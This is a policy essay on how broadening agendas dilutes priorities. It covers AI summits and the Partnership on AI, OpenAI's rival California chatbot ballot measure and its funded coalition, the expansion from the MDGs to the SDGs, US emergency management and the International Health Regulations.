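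During the mass protests of June 2020, Amazon and Microsoft announced temporary halts to sales of facial recognition to American police. The timing suggests that the protests influenced the companies more than discussions among coalition members did.

Other critics of the technology remained members and kept campaigning for bans through their own organizations. This can work for a group with its own staff and funds, because it can benefit from the joint body without needing that body to speak for it. Access Now seems, from its letter, to have reasoned differently. It wanted to put its efforts where they would have the most impact, and meetings take time even when they produce no results.

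The Partnership has since moved closer to the subjects of the AI summits. *Building Momentum*, which it wrote the week after the New Delhi summit, describes an official event there on monitoring the effects of AI agents. A Singaporean minister and a Microsoft executive gave the keynotes, and the panel included someone from Google DeepMind and a University of Pretoria professor who sits on the Partnership's board. The Partnership also released two reports on AI assurance, the ways outsiders can check that a system does what its developer promises. It started work on the larger report, which took a year, after the Paris summit, where it thought nobody had defined what good assurance involves.

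The Partnership promised to do two things before Geneva: hold regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts, and track the commitments from every summit in the series to say "exactly where we stand on implementation". The tracking could matter for catastrophic risk, because the New Delhi signatories did not mention the promises that companies had made in Seoul, so someone else needs to keep track of them. The Partnership knows the companies well, but it also depends on their cooperation. If its tracker names the companies that broke a promise, that would be good evidence that the industry members don't control the results. Reporting only averages would leave that question as open as it was in 2020.

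### OpenAI's rival ballot measure

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises parents about technology, spent 2025 pushing for a strict California law on children's use of chatbots. The bill, AB 1064, would have required companies to make companion chatbots meet basic safety standards before offering them to minors. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, and Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by the industry. Newsom signed a milder chatbot law the same month.

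California lets campaigners who collect enough signatures put a law directly to voters, so Common Sense Media rewrote its bill as a ballot measure for November 2026. On December 5, 2025, the lawyer Thomas Hiltachk filed a competing measure, the *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025). Ballotpedia (2025) identified it as OpenAI's.

Hiltachk's text largely repeated the milder law that Newsom had just signed, which was due to take effect on January 1 anyway. The filing would have made two practical differences. First, any later change to the law would have needed two-thirds of each house of the legislature and would have had to further the measure's purposes. Second, the text included a clause naming the Common Sense measure, under which the one with more votes would have cancelled the other if both had passed.

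The second difference gave OpenAI something to bargain with. If 55% of voters had approved the Common Sense measure and 60% had approved OpenAI's, Common Sense Media would have won a majority and still lost. Both titles promised safe AI, and few voters would have read either text. OpenAI could also outspend the nonprofit on advertising. The risk of losing gave Common Sense Media a reason to concede more in negotiations, just as voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model accept a larger school budget when the fallback is worse.

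On January 9, 2026, the two organizations announced they would support a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. CalMatters (2026) quotes Steve Padilla, the state senator who had written the milder law, calling the merger a significant breakthrough, although he thought lawmakers should handle the subject. At least one other California initiative proposed that winter did concern catastrophic risk. It would have let a state commission slow or stop the development of an AI model, but it was not part of the deal.

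### The three texts compared

Common Sense Media (2026) described the merged measure as "authored by Common Sense Media". But Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, the law firm that had filed OpenAI's proposal, filed the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) as the first amendment to it. Common Sense Media could still have written the text, but the official proponent of a California measure can amend or withdraw it, so OpenAI's side kept that power either way.

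The content of the original Common Sense proposal comes from an official summary, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025).

| Subject | Common Sense Media's proposal | OpenAI's proposal | Merged measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI products that children use or that process their data, and companion chatbots, including those in games and voice assistants | Companion chatbots, with exceptions for many game bots and voice assistants | Chatbots open to the general public, with exceptions for voice assistants and bots on a narrow topic |
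| Product bans | No products that pose an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18 | None | None |
| Outside checks | Independent audits, with summaries in a public database | None, but a yearly public report on suicide prevention | Yearly independent audits, with full reports confidential and brief summaries public |
| State penalties | $25,000 per violation | None | Up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct or false information |
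| Damages for families | $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater | $1,000 per violation or the actual damages, whichever is greater | The same as OpenAI's proposal, but only for duties in the 2025 law |
| Children's data | No sale or sharing without consent, which must come from a parent for children under 13 | Nothing | No sale or sharing without a parent's consent for anyone under 18, with exceptions, and no targeted advertising |
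| Schools | A ban on internet devices in school time, and regular reviews of teaching about AI | Nothing | Nothing |

The merged measure was much better for children than OpenAI's proposal. OpenAI's December text had special rules only for users a company knew to be minors, while the merged text required companies to estimate every user's age. Companies also had to assess risks to children each year, offer parental controls and take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to depend on it. For children's data, the merged text required parental consent up to a higher age than Common Sense Media itself had proposed.

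The biggest losses from the Common Sense proposal were the product bans and the ability to sue. Suppose a company ignores one of the new safety duties and a child suffers an injury that costs the family $200,000. The family could have asked for at least $600,000 under the original proposal. Under the merged measure, only the state attorney general could enforce the new duties, with a penalty of at most $10,000 for a willful violation, though the family could still sue for actual harm under other state laws.

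Common Sense Media had reached the deal without the other child-safety and consumer groups that had lobbied for AB 1064. John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy called this the first alarm bell, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. On February 4, he and representatives of seven other groups sent legislators a letter reviewing the measure clause by clause.

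Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) object most strongly to the definition of "severe harm", on which the duties to assess and reduce risk depend. The definition covered "significant physical injury" from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. It would not have covered severe depression that a chatbot caused in a child who was physically unhurt. They also criticize the low penalties, the confidential audits and the two-thirds rule, which would have made it hard for the legislature to respond to new dangers.

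Some other objections are weaker. Bennett and colleagues write that companies would have to warn parents only when they were certain that a child "will" suffer severe harm, but in the filed text a "material risk" was enough. They also suggest that the measure would block class actions generally. The relevant clause protects a family's right to sue individually and conspicuously omits class actions. A court might have read that omission as blocking them, but the clause does not forbid them outright.

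Jim Steyer, the chief executive of Common Sense Media, had presented the deal as strategy. LAist reports that he was prepared to use any political tool to get most of what he wanted for children. Common Sense Media didn't answer the letter's objections directly, but said the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country "whether it's passed by the voters or the legislature". Steyer had made his concessions before bargaining with legislators began, and Bennett was puzzled by the tactics. He said campaigners usually propose something very strong and then use it to bargain.

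### Who paid for the coalition

The campaign group Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition appeared in public on March 17. Most public information about it comes from one San Francisco Standard investigation, which several outlets summarized, so their agreement adds little evidence. According to Mysterium VPN's company blog, which recounts the findings, three lawyers for OpenAI had formed the committee on January 8, the day the merged measure was filed, and OpenAI provided all of its money. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* cites The Wall Street Journal for the $10 million that OpenAI pledged to promote the measure.

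The coalition had asked child-safety groups in February to endorse a set of policies. Its emails described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense", and neither its homepage nor its list of members mentioned OpenAI. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports that some of the people involved were surprised to learn who was paying, and the leader of one nonprofit described "a very grimy feeling". Futurism calls the coalition a front group and reports that the child-safety groups had no indication that OpenAI had founded, funded and directed it. At least two organizations left.

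OpenAI's support for the measure itself was public, since it had announced the deal jointly with Common Sense Media in January. Anyone who recognized the coalition's name could have guessed at a connection. But a group asked to endorse a list of child-safety policies reasonably wants to know whether it is joining other charities or a company that those policies would regulate, because if it is joining the company, it might ask for different clauses or refuse to endorse the list.

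The coalition doesn't fit the definition of agenda capture well, because OpenAI's lawyers created it and it had no earlier priorities to replace. OpenAI was using the reputations of the coalition's members. The January deal fits better, because a richer partner used its money and a rival filing to get the product bans and most of the families' new rights to sue removed from another group's proposal. But Common Sense Media agreed to the deal, and may have judged correctly that it would otherwise lose everything at the ballot.

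### From the ballot to Adam's Law

Opposition to the measure grew in March. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, joined child-safety and civil-society groups in a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw it completely. EPIC argued that the measure set a dangerous precedent by letting companies write the rules that govern them, and noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides or psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT.

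The dispute ended in the legislature. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after consulting ChatGPT. Padilla and state assembly members Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the bill. Bauer-Kahan had also written AB 1064, the bill Newsom vetoed.

The new law keeps much of the merged measure, including age checks, independent audits, parental controls and limits on targeted advertising. It goes further on the point that had troubled critics most, making companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from harming users' mental health (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). The outputs they must try to prevent include romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates a child from friends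 and family. Minors will also face time limits, and a company must alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

In an August 28 letter to Newsom supporting the bill, OpenAI (2026) presented it as building on the company's "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act". Steyer's defenders can make a similar case, because OpenAI lobbied against AB 1064 in 2025 and asked the governor to sign a strict law a year later. The January deal may have helped, since OpenAI would have found it awkward to oppose a bill that contained so much of its own measure. The lawsuits and the publicity about the coalition gave the company other reasons to seem cooperative.

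The groups that Common Sense Media had left out also deserve some of the credit. They took their objections to legislators, who could write their own text and didn't need OpenAI's money. Padilla had argued in January that hearings would let the public comment on the text, which voters can't amend on a ballot. Moving a text to a legislature doesn't reliably strengthen it, though, and the freeze campaigners saw a legislature weaken their demand. In California, two of the drafters had already spent a year on the subject, and one of them had written the stronger bill.

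Companies still had a good deal of access. OpenAI told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the negotiations. Anthropic argued successfully that the bill shouldn't apply to it because it doesn't allow users under 18. A person familiar with the talks described moments of "intense negotiation" but couldn't disclose which points caused them, so it's unclear what else the companies asked for or how much of it they got.

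## From the Millennium Development Goals to the Sustainable Development Goals

The United Nations' Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), which ran until 2015, were eight goals, mostly about poverty, disease and schooling in poor countries. The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which run until 2030 and apply to rich countries too, number 17. The list grew because many governments asked for additions and hardly any would give up a subject of their own to keep it short. This differs from the California measure, which OpenAI could reshape because it had more money than its partner. Critics have called the SDGs unworkable since they were a draft, but there is fairly little evidence that they took money or effort from the original subjects.

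### Eight goals from a small group

World leaders adopted the Millennium Declaration at a UN summit in September 2000. Vandemoortele (2011) recalls in *The MDG Story* that attention started to fade after a few months. In early 2001, Vandemoortele, then a UN official, and Michael Doyle, an adviser to Secretary-General Kofi Annan, gathered experts from across the UN, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD's committee of donor countries. In about six months, the group picked 18 targets from the declaration, such as halving extreme poverty, arranged them under eight goals and chose 48 indicators to measure them.

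The officials copied the targets word for word because they had no authority to change what governments had agreed. With some exceptions, they took only targets that had agreed indicators and solid data. Good governance, civil and political rights, the quality of education and the affordability of water were in the declaration but were left off the list. A rule like this lets drafters turn down a subject without calling it unimportant, but it also favors subjects that statisticians already measure.

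The process was informal. Mark Malloch-Brown, who then ran the UN Development Programme, remembers a small group working in a UN basement with "relative casualness" and almost forgetting the environment, according to CIVICUS's *Mark Malloch-Brown*. Governments never negotiated the list, and some resented it. Brookings' *Declaration of the MDGs* (2016) reports that American officials would say they supported the declaration's goals but not the MDGs, and that President Bush first used the name in public in September 2005.

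As the goals became famous, advocates of other causes asked for an "MDG-plus" list that would include theirs. Vandemoortele thought this would ruin the list, whose strength was that politicians, teachers and journalists could understand it. He argued that people could use the short list to promote causes it didn't mention. Someone who wanted roads, for instance, could point out that sick people need them to reach a hospital.

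### How the list grew to seventeen

At a conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 2012, governments agreed that the next goals should be "concise and easy to communicate, limited in number". The General Assembly gave the work to an Open Working Group with 30 seats, which 70 countries shared, mostly in pairs or groups of three. The ambassadors of Kenya and Hungary, Macharia Kamau and Csaba Kőrösi, chaired it. The group spent eleven months discussing more than 58 issues and hearing from 80 experts before negotiations began, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *13th Session of the UN General Assembly’s (UNGA) OWG on SDGs* (2014). Meanwhile, the UN organized consultations in more than 50 countries and a worldwide online survey.

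| Date in 2014 | Goals | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| February 21 | 19 "focus areas" | None yet |
| April 18 | 16 "focus areas" | About 150, after governments and other groups had proposed more than 300 |
| June 2 | 17 | 212 |
| June 16 | 15, in a list the chairs suggested | Not revised |
| July 19 | 17 | 169 |

The group did reject some proposals. The final text has just over half the targets that participants had proposed, Uruguay didn't get the goal on non-discrimination it wanted, and China kept the word "democracy" out. But the number of goals hardly changed after February.

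Requests came from many groups. The European Union wanted two goals on peaceful societies and the rule of law, and got one. Developing countries thought rich countries had neglected the eighth MDG, on global partnership, so they insisted that every goal have its own targets on money, technology and other help. These make up 62 of the 169 targets. Human rights groups, which had mostly ignored the MDGs at first, kept permanent staff in New York to lobby. The economist Stephan Klasen, writing in Rural 21's *SDGs* (2015), also names specialized UN agencies and charities with "pet" concerns. He blames the working group, and to a lesser extent an earlier panel of political leaders, for not fixing a low number at the start, since it is hard to refuse one more target after accepting a hundred.

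The list of goals stayed long because delegates resisted merging them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *12th Session of the UN General Assembly’s (UNGA) OWG on SDGs* (2014) reports that when the chairs and others suggested mergers, one delegate said the oceans had got very little attention under the MDGs, which had put all environmental issues together. Others feared that sustainable consumption would "lose space" if it shared a goal with climate change, or that adding inequality to the poverty goal would dilute the focus on poverty. Developing countries refused to merge the two economic goals because they counted five or six social goals and four or five environmental ones.

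These delegates used the fear of priority dilution to argue against a shorter list, and each had a point. Suppose that attention divides equally among the goals, so that each of the 17 gets 5.9% of it. If the countries that care most about the oceans give up their goal, they lose that whole share, and each of the other 16 goals gains less than 0.4 percentage points. Everyone might be better off with ten goals, but no country wants to be the first to give up its own.

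Langford (2016), in *Lost in Transformation*, describes the result as a stalemate in which almost all states complained about the number of goals and none offered to trade away its own. The stalemate continued after the talks ended. David Malone, then head of the United Nations University, wrote in its *Sustainable Development Goals gruesome sausage making* that some ambassadors had instructions from home to reopen the text and cut the number of goals, but were reluctant to do so after such arduous negotiations. An Oxfam America blog post from that autumn argued for fewer goals but also called for the final list to cover the old poverty goals, extreme inequality and climate change. In December 2014 Ban Ki-moon, Annan's successor as Secretary-General, declined to drop any of the 17, as Inter Press Service's *U.N.’s 17 Sustainable Development Goals Remain Intact* (2014) reported, and world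 leaders adopted them all the following September.

### What happened to the money

If the new goals diluted the old ones, health and education should have lost aid to subjects like oceans and cities. The broadest test is AidData's *Financing Agenda 2030* (2023), which compares the last six years of the MDGs (2010 to 2015) with the first six of the SDGs (2016 to 2021). It sorted 2.7 million aid projects by goal, using software trained on 104,000 projects that students had sorted by hand.

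Health was the best-funded goal in both periods. Its funding rose from $140 billion to $209 billion, or from 14% to 16% of the aid that matched any of the goals, while education's share fell. Overall, the researchers found "more continuity than broadening". The new subjects received very little. Ocean protection, whose supporters had fought for a separate goal, received $1.4 billion in six years, about 0.1% of the total.

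A subject's place on the list of goals seems to have had little effect on its share of aid. Water and sanitation went from a target under the environment goal to a goal of their own, but their share of aid fell slightly. Poverty went from one of eight goals to one of 17, but its share grew.

The second period in these averages includes two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, which led donors to spend more on health, so a comparison that stopped in 2019 would better isolate the effect of the goals. The sorting also doesn't measure what a project achieved.

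The study's best evidence of dilution is in how aid was divided among countries, rather than among subjects. For every dollar of goal-related aid to lower-middle-income countries, low-income countries received $1.54 in 2010 and $1.05 in 2021. The MDGs focused mainly on the poorest people, so a broader agenda may have made it easier to spend elsewhere. But AidData describes a shift that began before 2015 and sped up afterward, and some of it could be due to countries rising out of the low-income category.

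Even a list of 169 targets can skew funding by what it leaves out. *The Impact of the SDGs on Donors' Choices* (Heleta, Cochrane and Al-Mannai, 2025) points out that governments promised more scholarships for students from developing countries, many of whom use them to study in donor countries, but specified no support for universities in the students' home countries.

### What governments and companies did with the goals

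In 2022 a team of 61 scholars published a review of more than 3,000 studies, from 2016 to April 2021, of the SDGs' political effects. They found that the goals had changed how governments and international bodies talk about development, but had rarely changed laws or budgets. Governments tended to carry out the goals that suited policies they already had. Paraguay, for example, never merged the SDGs with the national plan it had adopted a year before the goals, and worked on the SDGs mostly with agribusiness companies.

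The reviewers also warn of "SDG washing", in which a company describes its usual business in the language of whichever goals fit. They cite research in which 70% of chief executives saw the goals as a powerful way to speed up their companies' work on sustainability, which could mean real changes or only better publicity.

Malone predicted in early 2015 that governments would pick the goals they preferred from the list. AidData's figures partly support this. Of 89 donors, 33 increased both the amount they gave to goal-related work after 2015 and its share of their spending, while 15 reduced both. Denmark was among the 15, although it had based its aid strategy directly on the SDGs.

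These findings don't show that a shorter list would have done better. The reviewers couldn't observe what would have happened with ten goals instead of seventeen, and most of the studies they read came from English-language journals and predate the pandemic's full effects. The findings can support either side of the argument about dilution. If the goals have little effect on spending, adding more of them can't have diverted much money from health. But the goals may have little effect because there are so many of them.

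The MDGs are the obvious comparison, but their effects are also uncertain. Langford thinks a short list of goals can boost neglected subjects, and finds limited evidence that the MDGs sped up progress on sanitation and maternal deaths. He finds little sign that they caused progress on extreme poverty or HIV/AIDS, which already had plenty of attention. Malone notes that the world met the target of halving extreme poverty early because of China's growth, which few people would attribute to the MDGs.

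### The pandemic, debt and aid cuts

The SDGs are far behind schedule. In the United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026), 139 of the 169 targets have enough data to show a trend. Of these, 36% are on track or making moderate progress, 49% are progressing too slowly, and 15% have regressed since 2015. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a UN-linked research group that once proposed a list of ten goals, expects the world to meet only 16% of the targets by 2030, according to Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026).

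Much of the shortfall has causes other than the length of the list. The pandemic closed schools, interrupted health care and redirected aid. By extending the trends from 2015 to 2019, AidData estimated that clean energy received $12 billion less in 2020 and 2021 than it otherwise would have, and cities $5.5 billion less. The pandemic displaced those subjects, and presumably would have done so under a shorter list too. The UN also names conflict, slow growth, climate change and rising debt, which leaves poor countries with less to spend on any goal.

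Total official aid then fell by a record 23% in 2025, and the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts a further 6.9% fall the next year. Global health aid dropped by more than a fifth in 2025, to $39.1 billion, less than half its 2021 peak, according to Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025). Most of this decline came from large donors, above all the United States, which planned to cut its health aid by two-thirds in a year, Euronews reported.

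Dilution doesn't explain a fall like this, because the money did not go to the other 16 goals. The long list might have contributed indirectly, since a government that dislikes its language on climate or gender can reject the whole framework, including child health. The US government now opposes the framework. But the Bush administration also kept its distance from the MDGs. Its officials were still avoiding the name in 2003, when it started PEPFAR, the largest program against HIV/AIDS that any country has funded. American health aid has depended much more on which administration is in power than on the number of UN goals.

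### The case for the longer list

The short list had serious gaps. It had no target for reducing inequality and no goal on climate change. Rich countries promised aid, debt relief and fairer trade, but mostly without numbers anyone could hold them to. The Caribbean activist Peggy Antrobus called the MDGs the "Most Distracting Gimmick". Even Vandemoortele, who helped write them, came to think the world was missing its targets mainly because the poorest people had gained so little from national progress. A country can cut its average child mortality sharply while the poorest fifth of families see almost no change.

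The way officials had chosen the MDGs was also a grievance. Poor people and most of their governments had no say in a list that was supposed to be about the poor. The SDG consultations were a real improvement, though governments still controlled the text. Kamau reminded civil-society groups that the talks were between governments and asked them to "respect the sanctity of this room".

Some defenders think the length of the list is a virtue. A Brookings scholar worried about presenting 17 goals to the public until he described them to his mother, who said, "It sounds like they didn’t fake it" (Brookings' *Why 17 is a beautiful number*). Many feminist and human rights groups valued the length because it made room for sexual and reproductive rights. Langford adds that each field now has a goal that its ministries, charities and UN agencies can cite when they ask for money or criticize a government.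 He is less impressed by the content. For example, the target on income inequality doesn't specify how fast it should fall, and countries review their own progress voluntarily.

The fear that the long list would require too many indicators turned out to be exaggerated. Klasen reported in 2015 that UN statisticians expected to need about 1,000, which he thought would overwhelm poor countries. The UN settled on fewer than 250, and data now exist for nearly all of them, up from about half of them a decade ago.

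### Where AI coalitions resemble this case

In both the SDG talks and the AI summits, the people drafting a text see little immediate downside to adding to it. A delegate who accepts another government's paragraph faces no trouble that day, while refusing it can start a fight. The two processes also have similar histories. In each, a small group set a narrow agenda, those it had left out objected, and the next rounds were broader. Langford finds that global water targets have alternated between narrow and broad for decades, from a simple goal in the 1980s to a broad set in the 1990s, then a single narrow target under the MDGs and a broad set again in 2015.

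The comparison fails on the most important point, however, because the SDG drafters kept the founding subjects. Governments agreed early that poverty, food, health, education, gender and water should all be goals, and then argued about what to add. The New Delhi summit had seven themes, fewer than the eight MDGs, and catastrophic risk still wasn't one of them. The length of the list therefore can't by itself explain how a founding subject disappears.

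The SDGs and AI summit declarations also serve different purposes. The SDGs are meant to guide spending for 15 years, with indicators and a yearly report, so researchers can check spending records for dilution. An AI summit declaration has no budget, and the next host can write a new one from scratch. A declaration mainly signals what governments intend, so removing a sentence may matter more than it would in a framework that donors already fund. The closest equivalent to aid spending is each government's funding for its own AI testing institute, which a summit declaration may influence about as weakly as the SDGs influenced donors.

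Health kept its funding after 2015 largely because it had its own institutions. PEPFAR and the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria internationally, both date from the early MDG years, and together they spent almost $85 billion in sub-Saharan Africa between 2010 and 2021. The oceans had a goal but no comparable institutions to fund it. For people who worry about AI catastrophe, this suggests that a well-funded testing institute is worth more than a theme at the next summit. Such institutions offer limited protection, though, because so much of the money for health came from one country that could withdraw it.

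Formal UN talks on what should follow the SDGs are due to begin in 2027, according to SDSN's *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026). If the pattern in water targets holds, governments will want a shorter list of goals, and the delegates who defended the goals on oceans, cities and consumption in 2014 will have to decide whether to give them up.

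## All-hazards planning in emergency management and health security

All-hazards planning uses one set of plans and capacities for every kind of emergency. A city needs working radios, ambulances and shelter whether it faces a flood, an earthquake or a bomb, so it can buy them once. This is a good argument for a broad agenda, because preparing for one disaster also helps with most others. Aid for the oceans, by contrast, does little for primary schools. Emergency planning is therefore a case where adding subjects should be least likely to harm the original one.

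American emergency management began with a catastrophic risk, nuclear war, and later expanded to cover other hazards. Health planning also expanded, from a short list of diseases to any event serious enough to cross borders. Both efforts built capacity that was useful for many hazards, but both had trouble keeping the rarest and worst events a priority.

### From nuclear attack to floods

| Year | What Congress or the president did | What gained priority | What lost it |
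|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Set up civil defense against attack | Nuclear attack | Natural disasters, which stayed mainly a state and local job |
| 1976 and 1981 | Opened civil defense resources to natural disasters | Natural disasters | Nuclear attack |
| 1979 | Merged several agencies into the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Nuclear attack, during the 1980s | Natural disasters |
| 1994 | Repealed the civil defense law | Natural disasters | Nuclear attack |
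| 2003 | Moved FEMA into the Department of Homeland Security | Terrorism | Natural disasters |
| 2006 | Strengthened FEMA after Hurricane Katrina | Natural disasters | Terrorism, in part |

The Federal Civil Defense Act became law in January 1951, less than two years after the first Soviet atomic test. Local civil defense offices soon did more than prepare for bombs. In *The Forgotten Lessons of Civil Defense for the Homeland Security Era*, Patrick Roberts points out that they trained volunteers and taught people about fire and flood safety. He notes that scholars tend to overlook this work because they concentrate on how poorly the country could have withstood an attack. The local officials' choice is easy to understand, since they had to deal with regular floods but never a Soviet bombing.

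Congress gradually made this official. In 1976 it recognized that the civil defense organization could also help after natural disasters, and in 1981 it let states spend civil defense money on them, on the condition that the spending contribute to preparedness for attack and not detract from it. This was a legal safeguard against priority dilution, but it would have been very hard to enforce. A new radio plainly serves both purposes, but a county official who spends a week on flood maps has a week less for fallout shelters, and nobody could measure how much less ready that made the county for a war that hadn't happened.

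President Carter created FEMA in 1979, partly because state governors were tired of dealing with a different federal office for each kind of emergency. Putting every hazard under one agency didn't settle which had priority, and the Reagan administration put nuclear attack first again. It proposed a seven-year, $4.2 billion civil defense program, much of it for evacuating cities. Congress provided far less, and some local governments refused to plan for evacuation. FEMA then responded slowly to Hurricane Hugo in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and critics partly blamed its preoccupation with war.

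In 1994, three years after the Soviet Union broke up, Congress repealed the civil defense law and moved what was left of it into the main disaster relief act, where attack became one hazard among many. Congress did this openly and for a reason most people would accept, so it looks like legitimate reprioritization. But Russia still had thousands of warheads, and preparation for an attack had shrunk more than the danger of one. Opponents of civil defense would answer that the country lost nothing, because no shelter program could have protected it from a full-scale attack. They are probably right about the cities that Soviet missiles would have hit, but less so about places downwind, where shelter from fallout could have saved many people.

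### Terrorism and Hurricane Katrina

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security. FEMA, with about 2,500 permanent employees, joined the department of roughly 180,000 in 2003. In a directive that year, the president told the department to prepare for all hazards, with a special emphasis on terrorism.

*Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers the department's grants to first responders such as police, firefighters and ambulance crews. It was released 18 days before Katrina reached Louisiana. For fiscal year 2005, Congress gave almost $2.4 billion to three programs aimed at terrorism and about $960 million to programs for all hazards, so about 71% of the money went to the terrorism programs. The largest of the three had grown from about $109 million in 2001 to almost $1.1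 billion, and one for big cities had grown from $21 million to $885 million.

The all-hazards programs had also grown, but more slowly, so at first the share of funding for natural disasters fell, though the amount did not. Then funding for the largest of these programs, which helps fire departments, fell from $750 million in 2004 to $715 million in 2005, and the administration proposed $500 million for 2006.

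Terrorism also dominated the planning. The White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 scenarios for the department to plan around, and 12 were terrorist attacks. The department said it hadn't ranked them by risk and was using them only to work out what responders must be able to do. The resulting list of 36 capabilities gives this defense some support, because GAO found that 30 of them, such as search and rescue, were useful after both attacks and natural disasters. State and local officials also said they had found a second use for most of the equipment they received.

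Of 39 fire, police and other departments that answered a GAO question about federal training, exercises and grants, 31 said these did not focus on all hazards. One official worried about equipment "rotting on the shelf". GAO did not choose the departments at random, so the result may not hold nationally, but the complaint makes sense for a town that floods every few years and has no obvious target for terrorists.

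Towns like that did get some of the terrorism money. The 2005 rules guaranteed each state at least 0.75% of the main homeland security grant, and these minimums used up 40% of the total. So terrorism preparedness, which had displaced other priorities, had its own funding spread thinly across the states, for much the same reason that no country would give up its own development goal.

Hurricane Katrina killed well over a thousand people in August 2005. In July 2004, FEMA had run an exercise called Hurricane Pam, about a major storm flooding New Orleans, but the plans that were meant to follow were unfinished when Katrina arrived. In some respects FEMA did more after Katrina than it ever had, and its capacity might well have been enough for an ordinary hurricane.

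*Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina* (McCarthy, Reese and Schwemle, 2006) summarizes the causes identified by official investigations, including questionable decisions by leaders, overwhelmed communications and gaps in legal authority. FEMA could have had all of these problems even if it had spent the previous four years focused only on hurricanes, so the focus on terrorism can't be blamed for everything that went wrong.

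In 2006 Congress passed a reform act that gave FEMA new powers and "a more robust preparedness mission", according to the agency's *Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act*. FEMA stayed in the Department of Homeland Security, but the act made it a distinct body whose functions the department could not simply transfer elsewhere. Grant funding shifted more slowly. By 2019 the two largest terrorism programs together received about $1 billion a year, roughly half their 2005 funding, while the main all-hazards planning grant had nearly doubled from $180 million.

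Even these protections depend on who is in power. NPR's *Hurricane Katrina forced changes at FEMA. Trump is rolling them back* (2025) reported that several of the reforms faced an uncertain future. The Trump administration argued that federal disaster responses had been chronically slow and inadequate, which is similar to what people said about FEMA before the reforms.

### Why the newest disaster wins

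For most of this period, officials could truthfully say they were preparing for all hazards, but the phrase fits almost any order of priorities, so it did little to protect any particular order. Priorities usually changed after a disaster, as they did after Hurricane Andrew, September 11 and Hurricane Katrina, or when a powerful department took charge. Congress and the president publicly ordered the shift to terrorism, so "agenda capture" describes even that change poorly, although FEMA was in a weak position to resist a department so much larger than itself.

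Reacting to a disaster is reasonable, because a disaster is evidence about what can happen, but dangers that have never struck get neglected. Elections make this worse. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage, yet they found that American voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. A legislator who wants to be reelected therefore has little reason to spend on a catastrophe that nobody has seen. This is one argument for forcing the subject onto the agenda by law, as Congress did in 2022 when it required assessments of global catastrophic risk.

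### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations are the main binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks. By the 1980s they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When SARS, a new and deadly coronavirus, spread from China in 2003, the regulations did not require China to report it. The World Health Organization's members adopted a much broader version in May 2005, which took effect two years later.

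Under the new rules, a government that learns of a worrying event must notify the WHO within 24 hours if at least two of four conditions are met: the effect on public health is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, and there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. The rules apply to illness "irrespective of origin or source", so they cover a chemical leak or a deliberate release as well as a natural outbreak.

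The drafters added to the general rule by naming four diseases that governments must report even if there is only one case: smallpox, wild polio, SARS and any new type of human influenza. Naming these diseases stops a government from deciding that the first case is too small to matter. Governments must also always check a second list of diseases, which includes cholera and plague, against the four questions. The European Union's code for AI companies later took a similar approach, requiring companies to consider a few named risks and to look for others.

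Breadth was also useful because no list of diseases could have included the one that appeared in Wuhan in 2019. The virus was related to SARS, but the disease was new, so the old regulations would not have covered it. The 2005 rules did require China to report it, though whether China did so quickly enough is still disputed.

The new regulations, however, had only one level of international alarm, which covered very different events. The WHO declared eight emergencies between 2009 and 2024. One was for polio, and the wild virus paralyzed fewer than 400 people in each of those years after the declaration. Another was for Covid-19, which caused more than seven million reported deaths. In June 2024, after almost two decades with a single level, governments agreed to add a higher one, the "pandemic emergency", for diseases that threaten to overwhelm health systems and disrupt whole societies.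 It took effect in September 2025, although the United States had rejected the changes.

### What readiness scores leave out

Countries score their own readiness under the regulations every year. Since 2016 they have also been able to invite outside experts to rate them from 1 to 5 on a range of indicators. The 2022 version of the outside evaluation has 56 indicators, on subjects including vaccination, food safety and antibiotic resistance. Three of them, about 5%, deal directly with keeping dangerous pathogens secure or with cooperation between health officials and the police or other security services.

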